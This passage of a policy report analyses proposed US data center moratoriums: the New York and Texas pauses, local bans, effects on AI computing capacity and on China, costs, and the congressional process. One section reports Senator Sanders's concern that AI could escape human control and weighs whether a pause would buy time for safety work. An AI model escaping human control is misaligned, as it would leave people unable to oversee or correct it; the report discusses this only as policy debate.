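Trump has instead issued an executive order meant to speed up federal permits for data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* that Congress could restrain that effort through its control of spending. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the institute also calls on Congress to make clear that presidents cannot use emergency powers to override local zoning.

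### Federal or local control

Developers can respond to a local ban by moving to the next county. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line, where it would affect the same people's air and water. The company, xAI, kept its existing data centers in Memphis, so this looks more like expansion than relocation. The example still supports the institute's point that a city cannot keep out pollution from a site just beyond its border.

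The argument is even stronger for electricity rates. If one county in PJM rejects a 200 MW data center and a neighboring county accepts it, demand in the capacity auction may rise as much as if the first county had accepted it. Households in both counties then face the higher price, although the first county avoids the noise and traffic.

This supports a rule for a whole regional grid more than one for the whole country. A halt in Virginia would do little for electricity rates in Missouri, which is outside PJM, Virginia's regional grid. Kansas City could deal with many of the complaints in Quality Hill by refusing the project.

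A federal ban would be harder to challenge than a local one. Cities have only the powers their states give them, and state law can limit how they use a moratorium and how long it lasts, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. The law firm Vorys warned that many moratoriums may be vulnerable to statutory, procedural and constitutional challenges, with the status of pending projects among the main issues. Congress would still face the constitutional questions, but it would not have to comply with state zoning law.

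States can bar local governments from limiting data centers, as West Virginia does, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. For residents there who oppose a project, a federal moratorium might be the only way to halt it.

But a national moratorium would also overrule communities that want data centers. Under a federal ban, the Edgerton council's approval of its data center would have had no effect. The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill is inconsistent on this point, because it would eventually require that communities have the power to approve or reject data centers, but until then they could only reject them.

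The larger risk to local control comes when the moratorium ends. A federal construction ban would not stop states from imposing stricter rules of their own, but a later law that guaranteed stable rates might replace those rules. Technology companies would have a strong incentive to accept the guarantee only if Congress also barred states from going further. Congress could do this by overriding all state limits on data centers, or only those that differ from the federal rules. It could instead set a national minimum and let states exceed it, as the Clean Air Act generally does for factories and power plants.

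The AI Now Institute proposes a clause that would protect stricter state and local rules, but the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill does not include one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt on state AI regulation that would also have covered state rules on data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action. The halt exempted state laws that sped up permits and zoning for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with Hawley in the majority. He has not said whether his own guarantee would let states keep stricter rules.

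## What happened where states and localities paused data centers

The governors of New York and Texas paused approvals for data centers in 2026 without waiting for new laws. New York's pause was still in force in early December, but it covers only one state agency's permits. The Texas freeze on environmental permits lasted less than eight weeks, and an automated state system kept approving construction for the first four. Hundreds of cities and counties have also restricted data centers, many too recently to measure the results.

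### New York's pause on environmental permits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside permit applications for data centers that can use 50 MW or more until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of the industry. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

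The pause applies to "discretionary" permits, which officials can refuse or attach conditions to, such as an air permit for a large bank of backup generators. It covers expansions as well as new sites, and it counts neighboring buildings together, so two 30 MW halls side by side would exceed the threshold. Applications the department judged complete before July 14 can go ahead. Towns can still issue zoning and building permits, and a developer that needs no discretionary permit from the department can still build. The order also does not change the queue of data centers waiting for a grid connection, which had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

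New York's pause exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reported. An AI company would probably lose if it argued that a site for developing new models is a research facility, since the order gives quantum computing and biomedicine as its examples of research and names AI computing as a cause of the problem.

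The study is a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole class of projects instead of a single site. According to ISOC LIVE's clause-by-clause summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, the study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public can comment in writing and at a hearing. Permits can resume once the department submits the final study, whatever it concludes.

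New York could therefore reopen permits before it has any new protection for ratepayers. Under the order, the Department of Public Service need only consider a fund that would make data centers pay upfront for grid improvements and insure other customers against abandoned projects. Hawley wants the protection in place before permits resume. His plan would do more for households if Congress passed it, but New York's pause is much more likely to end because a state agency can finish a study by itself.

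Developers worried more about which state would be next than about New York. In *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, who had also criticized the GRID Act, said that if a state as large as New York could pause permits, companies had to assume it could happen anywhere. Caleb Max, who runs the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, said things would get "a lot worse" unless companies started solving the problem. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. Only Maine's and New York's had passed the legislature, and neither governor had signed.

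### The stricter New York bill

The New York bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, passed on June 4 by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the bill would halt state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. That would include a 30 MW project, which Hochul's order does not cover.

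The bill would also require the state's Public Service Commission to create separate electric and water rates for large data centers, and it sets targets for renewable energy and efficiency. The separate electric rates matter more for household bills than the lower threshold does, because they would outlast the one-year halt and let regulators charge data centers for the equipment needed to serve them.

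Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, and the law firm Hodgson Russ thought she would probably veto it by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). New York's legislature can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, and this one had still not reached her on December 2, when supporters rallied for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

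### How the Texas freeze leaked

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had courted data centers for years. He signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large ones in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development", according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). He changed course in the summer of 2026, as rural communities turned against the projects and his reelection vote approached.

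On August 3, Texas Governor Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid until state regulators and ERCOT, the grid operator, had audited every project. ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it had ever served, with about 90 percent of that for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, owners, power and water sources, and plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT would refuse to connect any project that did not comply. Data centers already operating could continue to do so, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

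The August order did little to stop data centers that generated their own power, because they could bypass ERCOT's approval. ERCOT also doesn't cover the whole state. On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning agency had finished their audits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), a reprint from the Texas Tribune, described this as an apparent attempt to close the gap. Hawley could face the same problem, because his GRID Act would push new data centers off the grid, and a halt on grid connections would not affect them there.

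The commission did not fully carry out the September order. A company that wants to clear a large building site in Texas files a notice about how it will control polluted runoff, and the commission's online system approved those notices automatically, without requiring an employee to check whether the building was a data center. The approval lets crews raise and level the ground, and it is sometimes the last approval a project needs, according to *Portal Texas Used to 'Rubber Stamp' Data Centers Down* (Gault, 2026).

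On October 19, two watchdog groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, published records of 35 steps the commission had taken on data center permits since the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that the commission had approved runoff plans for 11 projects, fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 permits, certified seven emissions estimates and issued three public notices. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and said, "No permits have been approved."

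That defense covered most of the 35 steps but not the 11 runoff approvals. Within two days, the commission weakened it by suspending 17 construction approvals and shutting down the online system. Sam Law of FracTracker told Gault that the system had approved OpenAI and Amazon projects that same Monday and Tuesday. The commission then required paper applications so that its staff could look for data centers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system* (2026). Companies also used the system for many other air and water permits, so the shutdown must have inconvenienced businesses unrelated to data centers.

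The suspensions may not have stopped all the work. Law feared that contractors used to automatic approval would not hear about the suspensions and would keep building. Emissions certifications and public notices for structures that support data centers appeared to continue as before, according to Larned (2026) in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*.

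### How the Texas freeze ended

Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Her campaign website had called his moratorium "a scam" that he would probably lift the day after the election. On November 13, ten days after the election, his office notified the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again. One of the first was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 MW that would serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center in the Rio Grande Valley, according to Politico reporting cited by Mesa.

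It is unclear whether Texas met its own condition, because Abbott's September letter worded it in two ways. He wrote that data centers had to "complete" both audits, but also that agencies had to wait until the information "is acquired". ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects by November 5, which arguably satisfies the looser wording for the grid audit. But community impact was only one of the subjects Abbott had asked about, and his office's notice, as reported, did not mention the water audit. ERCOT was not due to publish its findings until December 10, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The commission therefore started approving projects before it could see the results, although Abbott had justified the pause by saying the commission would need to consider them.

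Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium on new permits, to last until the legislature passes protections. As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the environmental and utility commissions. She takes office on January 19, a week after the legislature convenes, so developers have about nine weeks from the restart to win approvals. Revoking an issued permit would be much harder than refusing a new one.

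Hinojosa's plan is closer to Hawley's than anything New York has done. She wants a law that makes developers show that households won't pay more for power or water, and she would block new permits until it passes. Texas legislators meet in regular session for only 140 days every two years. If they don't agree by the end of May 2027, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, let the halt run toward 2029 or lift it. Even a bill that passes in the spring would generally not take effect until September 1, 2027.

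### Local pauses and the November ballot measures

By August 12, cities and counties had passed more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* (Georgetown Climate Center). That total includes permanent bans and other limits, so the number of moratoriums is smaller. A week earlier, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote standards.

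These pauses commonly last between six months and two years. St. Charles County, near St. Louis, approved a six-month pause in July, and Independence and Jackson County, near Kansas City, did the same around that time. A Maryland county adopted a two-year pause. Exemptions vary, and the Independence and Jackson County pauses exempt projects that were already approved. This protects local governments from lawsuits by developers that have started building, but it often means that a pause adopted in response to one unpopular project can't stop that project.

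Officials who use a pause to write rules can draw on existing guides. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) draws on 17 of them, including one from Cuyahoga County, Ohio. That guide lists signs that an application may be for a data center even if the developer does not say so: a vague label such as "technology park", a limited liability company as the applicant, a large parcel, and heavy use of power and water. With this much guidance, six months should be enough for a county to draft a zoning ordinance, but it may not be enough to study the county's groundwater.

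Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3. Mesa cites a tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, in which the results of 40 of the measures favored restrictions or went against development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The 40 to 1 result overstates how widely residents agree. Residents who want a data center have little reason to petition for a vote, so votes tend to happen where opponents have already organized. Still, opponents could have lost some of these votes, and they almost never did.

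A group called Ottawa United proposed an ordinance to ban data centers in Ottawa, Kansas, and sued the city to get it on the ballot. On September 3, Judge Eric Godderz ordered the measure onto the November ballot (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Judge rules data center question will go on Ottawa's November ballot*). If Ballotpedia's tally includes that vote, the ban passed, because the pro-development side won only in Harwood. Such a ban has no end date, so unlike a moratorium, it does not require the city to write standards for data centers it might later accept.

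### How the state pauses compare

| | What stops | Smallest data center covered | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | State environmental permits | 50 MW | An agency submits its study |
| New York bill | State permits | 20 MW | One year passes |
| Texas order, August | New grid connections | Not stated | Regulators finish the grid audit |
| Texas order, September | State environmental permits | Not stated | Agencies finish the grid and water audits |
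| Hinojosa's plan | New permits | Not stated | The legislature passes protections |

In every halt in the table, the state withholds something a developer needs from it. Enforcement is easy because officials only have to refuse to sign, whereas a federal ban on construction would need inspectors. But this approach works only if officials know which applications are for data centers. In New York, the environmental department may require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves one. Texas's automatic system had no such check when Abbott issued his order. A question on the form and a rule requiring human review of every "yes" would have prevented most of the trouble.

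The type of permit a state pauses also determines which projects can avoid the pause. A gas plant for an off-grid data center needs an air permit, which both states' environmental orders cover, but it may need nothing from the grid operator. When Texas resumed environmental permits in November, developers who rely on the grid were still subject to Abbott's August order on grid connections, which was to last until the audit was complete. SpaceX's project, with its own power plant, stood to gain more from the restart than a data center waiting for a grid connection from ERCOT.

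An executive order is also easy to undo. Abbott's office restarted permits with a notice to one agency, and Hochul could withdraw her order without the legislature's approval. A moratorium in a federal statute would be harder to end this way, though an administration could still neglect to enforce it. The Texas commission's failure looks more like an oversight than sabotage, but it came to light only because outsiders read public records.

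### Rules, relocation and bills so far

Neither state's pause appears to have produced a binding new rule on who pays for data centers' power. New York's study is unfinished, and its environmental department has until July 2027 to report on whether it needs stronger water rules. Texas has at least collected information. If regulators enforce Abbott's August order strictly, the 32 projects that had not answered ERCOT by November 5 could lose their chance to connect. That would help households if it removed speculative projects from the forecast.

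Texas may also repeal its sales tax exemption. Twenty-three state senators support repeal, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Repeal would save the state money, but it would have little to do with the pause, because Abbott had already called for ending the tax break in June, before he ordered any pause.

Most local pauses are too recent to judge by the rules they produce. A six-month halt that began in July runs until January, and officials often finish ordinances near the deadline or extend the pause. The bans voters approved in November are already lasting rules, though courts may still strike some down.

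There is also little evidence yet that the state pauses drove projects elsewhere. The Texas freeze on environmental permits was so short that a developer would have lost more time finding a new site than waiting. New York's pause is long enough that it could affect where developers build, and Aton reported that increasingly varied local rules add time and expense, which gives companies a reason to look for places with looser rules. But companies seldom announce that they have dropped a site, and many never disclose that they were considering it.

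The pauses can't have changed household bills much either, because both states left operating data centers alone and the projects they paused were mostly years from drawing full power. If a one-year pause delays a data center's opening from 2029 to 2030, its neighbors avoid only what it would have added to their bills in 2029, unless the state uses the year to write better rules or the utility uses it to build more capacity. If the data center would have lowered rates, the neighbors lose a year of savings instead.

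A pause could affect prices sooner in a market like PJM's, which buys capacity years ahead based on forecasts. Texas has no capacity market, and New York buys most of its capacity only months in advance, so neither state is a good test of this. New York's pause could even raise bills elsewhere. If a developer moved a 200 MW project from western New York to Pennsylvania, the project would add demand to PJM's grid, where supply is already short.

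## What a national pause would do to AI computing and the economy

When one state pauses new data centers, developers can build in another. Under a national pause, they could only put more computing into existing buildings or build abroad. How much AI computing the world would lose depends mostly on how much capacity they could add in these two ways.

### What would keep running

The United States has more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 in development, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026). A construction halt would leave the operating centers open and stop or delay those in development. The 1,500 figure overstates the loss, however, because it includes "land banked" sites, which owners hold for possible later use. Pew found that about 39 percent of the planned data centers are in counties that have none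 today, and nearly half are in the South.

Existing data centers could still gain computing power by replacing old chips with newer ones. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as its H100, which came out in 2022, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Newer chips usually use more electricity too, so a site with a fixed power supply could run fewer of them, and its total computing power would grow less than 2.5-fold. The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill would forbid such upgrades at AI data centers. Hawley hasn't said whether he would allow them.

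A halt would come during very fast growth in computing power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. By another Epoch AI estimate, the record size for a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

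### How much construction would move abroad

Suppose that without a ban, companies would install a share *s* of the world's new AI computing capacity in the United States, and that with one, they would move a fraction *r* of that share abroad. The ban would then reduce the world's new capacity by roughly *s*(1 − *r*). With purely illustrative values of 0.7 for *s* and 0.3 for *r*, the reduction is 49 percent.

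Epoch AI's data on chip imports give an estimate of *s*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The US share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The more recent figure is better for predicting what a ban would displace.

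| Scenario | *s* | *r* | Fall in world additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.70 | 0.30 | 49% |
| US share since 2022 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 50% |
| US share in early 2026 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Half of US projects move | 0.78 | 0.50 | 39% |
| No US projects move | 0.78 | 0 | 78% |

At the recent growth rate, a 55 percent fall in capacity additions would still leave them slightly above the previous year's. The world would lose roughly a year's growth in new capacity, and total capacity would keep rising.

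There is no good estimate of *r*. The most useful evidence comes from a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the profits from a 100 MW AI data center in each of ten countries over 12 years. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay added to American projects, it dropped to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. An indefinite ban would be worse for developers than a one-year delay, so many would want to leave.

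Companies that wanted to move their data centers abroad would find it difficult. If the United States installs 78 of every 100 units of new capacity, the rest of the world installs 22. Moving 30 percent of the American share abroad would add 23 units, so other countries would have to roughly double what they install. Europe would struggle to absorb much of it. All of its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

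Building abroad also takes time. The Carnegie researchers estimate that going from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the time needed first to find land and get permission to use it. In the first year of a ban, *r* would therefore be close to zero, except for projects already underway abroad that had room for more chips.

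The Emirates could also become less attractive. In the study's scenario for a prolonged war with Iran, higher insurance and building costs and a one-year delay drop the country to sixth place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

The details of the law could matter more than any of this. The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill's export controls would bar American companies from shipping AI chips to most other countries, so *r* would stay near zero and the fall would approach 78 percent. Hawley has given no sign that he wants such controls.

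The model also counts every chip bound for the United States as lost or moved abroad, but some would go into existing buildings. If a quarter did, and 30 percent of the rest went abroad, the fall would be 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 41 percent. The one-quarter share is a guess, but a law that allowed upgrades would certainly reduce AI computing less than one that banned them.

An exemption for projects under construction would postpone most of the effect. If a typical American project takes two years, a halt that began in January 2027 and spared everything underway would barely reduce new capacity before 2029. Congress could pass the guarantee and lift the halt before a computing shortage became noticeable. The halt would affect developers much sooner because they could not start new projects.

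### Limits that already exist

Power and equipment shortages would delay many of these projects even without a ban. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The agency also found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment already limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support, and developers will not build them all.

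A ban adds no delay to a project that would have spent the next three years waiting for a transformer anyway. If 100 projects are scheduled to open in a given year but only 55 would have opened, the ban stops 55. Adding up announced projects therefore greatly overestimates the cost of a ban. The 78 percent figure doesn't need this correction because it counts chips that companies actually imported.

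The type of shortage also affects *r*. When chips are scarce, a chip that cannot be installed in Ohio will quickly sell elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. When powered buildings are scarce everywhere, there may be nowhere to install the same chip. The IEA describes both shortages occurring at once.

### Whether China would gain

The argument that a pause would help China has some merit. More computing power generally lets a company train more capable models and serve more customers. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's import data. A construction ban would slow American growth while China, which has no such ban, kept building. China also has the electricity to do so. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's vast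 expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap.

Worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. By a rough calculation, if the American total stayed frozen, China would catch up in a little over two years if its capacity grew at that rate, or in almost three if it only doubled each year. Neither proposed moratorium has an end date, so a halt could last that long.

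Both assumptions favor China, though. The American total would still grow unless the law stopped owners from installing newer chips. China's growth also depends on chips, which electricity cannot replace. China reportedly has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, along with chip sales and company documents, to estimate its computing power. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

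Huawei's Horinger site in China should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If work on Colossus 2 stopped today, Horinger would by then have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is a fair example of what China can build now, although one site is weak evidence of the national total. Of the more than 60 very large AI data centers operating or under construction in July 2026, three were in China, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

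Chip production is an even harder limit. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and its flagship chip does about a seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300. Together, these gaps give Nvidia a lead of roughly 25 to 1 in the total computing power of the chips it makes. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind through 2030. US export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the densest chips, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030.

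Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and an American construction ban would not help it make more chips. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad in September because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

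A national pause could leave Nvidia looking for new customers and give it a stronger reason to lobby for chip sales to China. If the United States allowed Nvidia to export three million of its H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. More American-owned data centers abroad could also create more opportunities for smuggling. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

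A one-year pause with export controls in place would probably leave the United States well ahead of China. A halt of several years that also banned upgrades could erase most of that lead, and looser chip exports would speed up the loss. Where Nvidia may sell its chips matters at least as much to competition with China as whether Congress stops construction.

### Whether slower construction would make AI safer

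Sanders wants a pause partly because he fears that AI could escape human control, a danger his bill's findings describe. The argument is that companies make models more capable partly by training them on more chips, but don't yet know how to make very capable models reliably safe. A wait for chips would give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to write rules. At the current pace, the largest data center site would grow about elevenfold in two years, and a two-year halt would prevent that growth.

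Critics reply that AI would keep improving anyway. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Stewart describes, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. A company could also train its next model on chips that now answer customers' questions, or link several existing sites for one training run, although linking sites is harder than using a single large one.

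The price evidence is a weaker answer to Sanders than it looks. It shows that companies can reproduce last year's performance cheaply, but not that they could build much stronger models with the chips they have. Researchers also find better algorithms partly by running many experiments that use chips, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much.

Newer hardware is a bigger problem for the plan. Li found that capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A halt that let owners replace old chips would still allow much of that improvement. Banning upgrades therefore makes sense for someone who wants to slow AI.

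During a pause, utilities could keep building power plants and power lines, and chip designers would keep improving their products. When the pause ended, developers might build in one year the data centers they would otherwise have built over three. Safety researchers would then lose some of the time the pause had given them, because capabilities could jump faster than before.

A pause would probably slow AI somewhat, but the delay would be useful only if people used it for work such as writing safety rules. The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill would at least require new safety rules before construction resumes, while Hawley's condition would not.

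### Investment and the cost of delay

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A halt would shrink the economy by less than that, partly because some of the money goes to sites abroad or to existing buildings. Chips and servers also account for the large majority of an AI data center's cost, and the United States imports most of them. Buying an imported chip adds nothing to GDP, so the immediate loss would come mainly from construction, American-made equipment and engineering.

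The loss to each developer would still be large. The Carnegie researchers estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center about $550 million over its life, or 5.5 percent of its value. Most of that is from delayed revenue, which would be nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At the same rate, a ban that held up 10,000 MW for a year would cost developers $55 billion. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private and the model relies on many contestable assumptions.

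The model's comparison of delay with other costs is probably more reliable than its totals, and it supports Hawley's case. In the model, doubling the price of electricity costs the data center $441 million, less than a one-year delay. A developer should therefore prefer even a very expensive promise to protect other customers to a year's halt. This is the best evidence that a moratorium would give Congress leverage over technology companies, although they might prefer to spend the money on defeating the moratorium.

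### Jobs and apprenticeships

Construction workers would feel a ban first. Ralph Oropeza, business manager of the Greater Kansas City Building and Construction Trades Council, told Higginbotham that the council "will oppose any moratorium" because pauses reduce apprenticeships. The council has a direct interest, since it represents unions whose members build data centers, and Oropeza did not say how many apprenticeships would be lost. But his point is sound, because apprentices need steady work to finish their on-the-job training, and a union with fewer projects will take on fewer of them. Some apprentices could work on power plants, factories or hospitals instead, and in a busy market many would.

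Most data center jobs are temporary construction jobs. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that a typical data center has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 full-time workers once it opens. If a one-year pause only delayed a project, most of these jobs would still come, but the United States would lose all of them if the developer moved the project abroad, for example to Finland.

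Industry estimates are far higher. In a study paid for by the Data Center Coalition, the accounting firm PwC credited data centers with 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. Most of those jobs are at suppliers, or at shops and restaurants where data center employees and suppliers' workers spend their wages. The method is common, but it gives a poor estimate of how a pause would affect employment. It covers the whole industry, including the more than 3,000 data centers that would stay open, and many of the people it counts would find other work.

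### Taxes after tax breaks

Local governments would lose only the taxes they had not already agreed to waive for developers. Suppose a campus would normally owe $100 million a year in property taxes. A year's delay would cost the city and its schools $25 million with a 75 percent waiver like the one on Google's Kansas City campus, or $10 million with a 90 percent cut like the one Independence gave Nebius. Supporters of the Nebius project promised local schools $463 million, which comes to about $23 million a year.

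State governments would lose less from a delay. Missouri has exempted data centers' equipment and electricity from sales tax since 2015, Higginbotham reported, and since 2025 Kansas has given the largest projects sales tax breaks that last 20 years. Equipment is most of what a data center buys, so these states give up most of the sales tax that data centers would otherwise pay.

The Carnegie model's estimates suggest that states give data centers larger tax breaks than necessary. Losing typical state tax incentives costs a 100 MW data center $338 million over its life, well below the cost of a year's delay. The researchers advise governments to offer faster approvals instead of subsidies. A state that ended its tax breaks alone might still lose projects to its neighbors. That couldn't happen during a national halt, so legislatures could use the time to repeal their tax breaks together.

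Many Americans expect local benefits. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026, and more of them thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and tax revenue than thought they were mostly bad. The survey measures opinion, and few respondents had probably seen a tax agreement.

### AI prices

A halt would probably make AI more expensive than it would otherwise be. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). With fewer new data centers, companies would have to raise prices, limit usage or offer weaker models. Prices might still fall each year as better software and chips cut costs, but they would fall more slowly.

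Owners of existing data centers would benefit. If scarcity raised the price of computing by 10 percent, a 100 MW site that earns $200 million a month would collect another $240 million a year. The companies with the most data centers today are the large technology firms that Hawley most often criticizes. Start-ups that rent their computing would pay more.

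## Whether Congress could pass a moratorium

Congress is very unlikely to impose a moratorium while Donald Trump is president, because he strongly favors data center construction and could veto the bill. Hawley's version, which he wanted Republicans to take up before Christmas, had almost no chance of passing. Within three weeks of his post, Congress passed a law to speed up construction of the power plants and power lines that data centers need. Hawley was one of only two Republican senators who voted against it.

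### How a moratorium bill would become law

In the House, a moratorium bill would probably go first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Most bills never leave committee because the chair doesn't hold a vote on them. House members can force a bill out with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, but they seldom defy their own leaders this way. A bill that gets out of committee usually goes next to the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and then needs a simple majority of the House.

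The Senate is harder because ending debate requires the votes of 60 of its 100 members. Leaders may have to win that vote twice, once to take up the bill and once to finish it. After they ask for each vote, the Senate waits until the second day to hold it, and then allows up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can therefore delay a bill by a week or more even if they are sure to lose.

The Senate can skip all of this by unanimous consent, but a single objection from Martin Heinrich stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*. A moratorium would have many more opponents. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote in March that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China", Daly reported.

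The Senate can pass certain budget bills with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. A construction ban would almost certainly be excluded. A tax on data centers' electricity would probably be allowed, so a narrow majority could discourage construction more easily than it could ban it.

The two chambers would then have to pass identical text and send it to the president. If he vetoed it, Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

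### Why the lame-duck session was too short

When Hawley posted on November 11, the outgoing Congress had less than eight weeks left, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. He had no bill. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had one, but Republican leaders controlled both chambers and had no reason to hold a vote on their opponents' bill.

Trump might not have needed to veto a late bill. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If a moratorium had reached him on December 23, the end of Hawley's six weeks, he would have had until January 4. The outgoing Congress ends on January 3, so Trump could have kept the bill from becoming law by leaving it unsigned, and Congress could not have held an override vote.

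Hawley's GRID Act and both versions of the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill will also lapse on January 3. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and go back to committee.

### The law Congress passed instead

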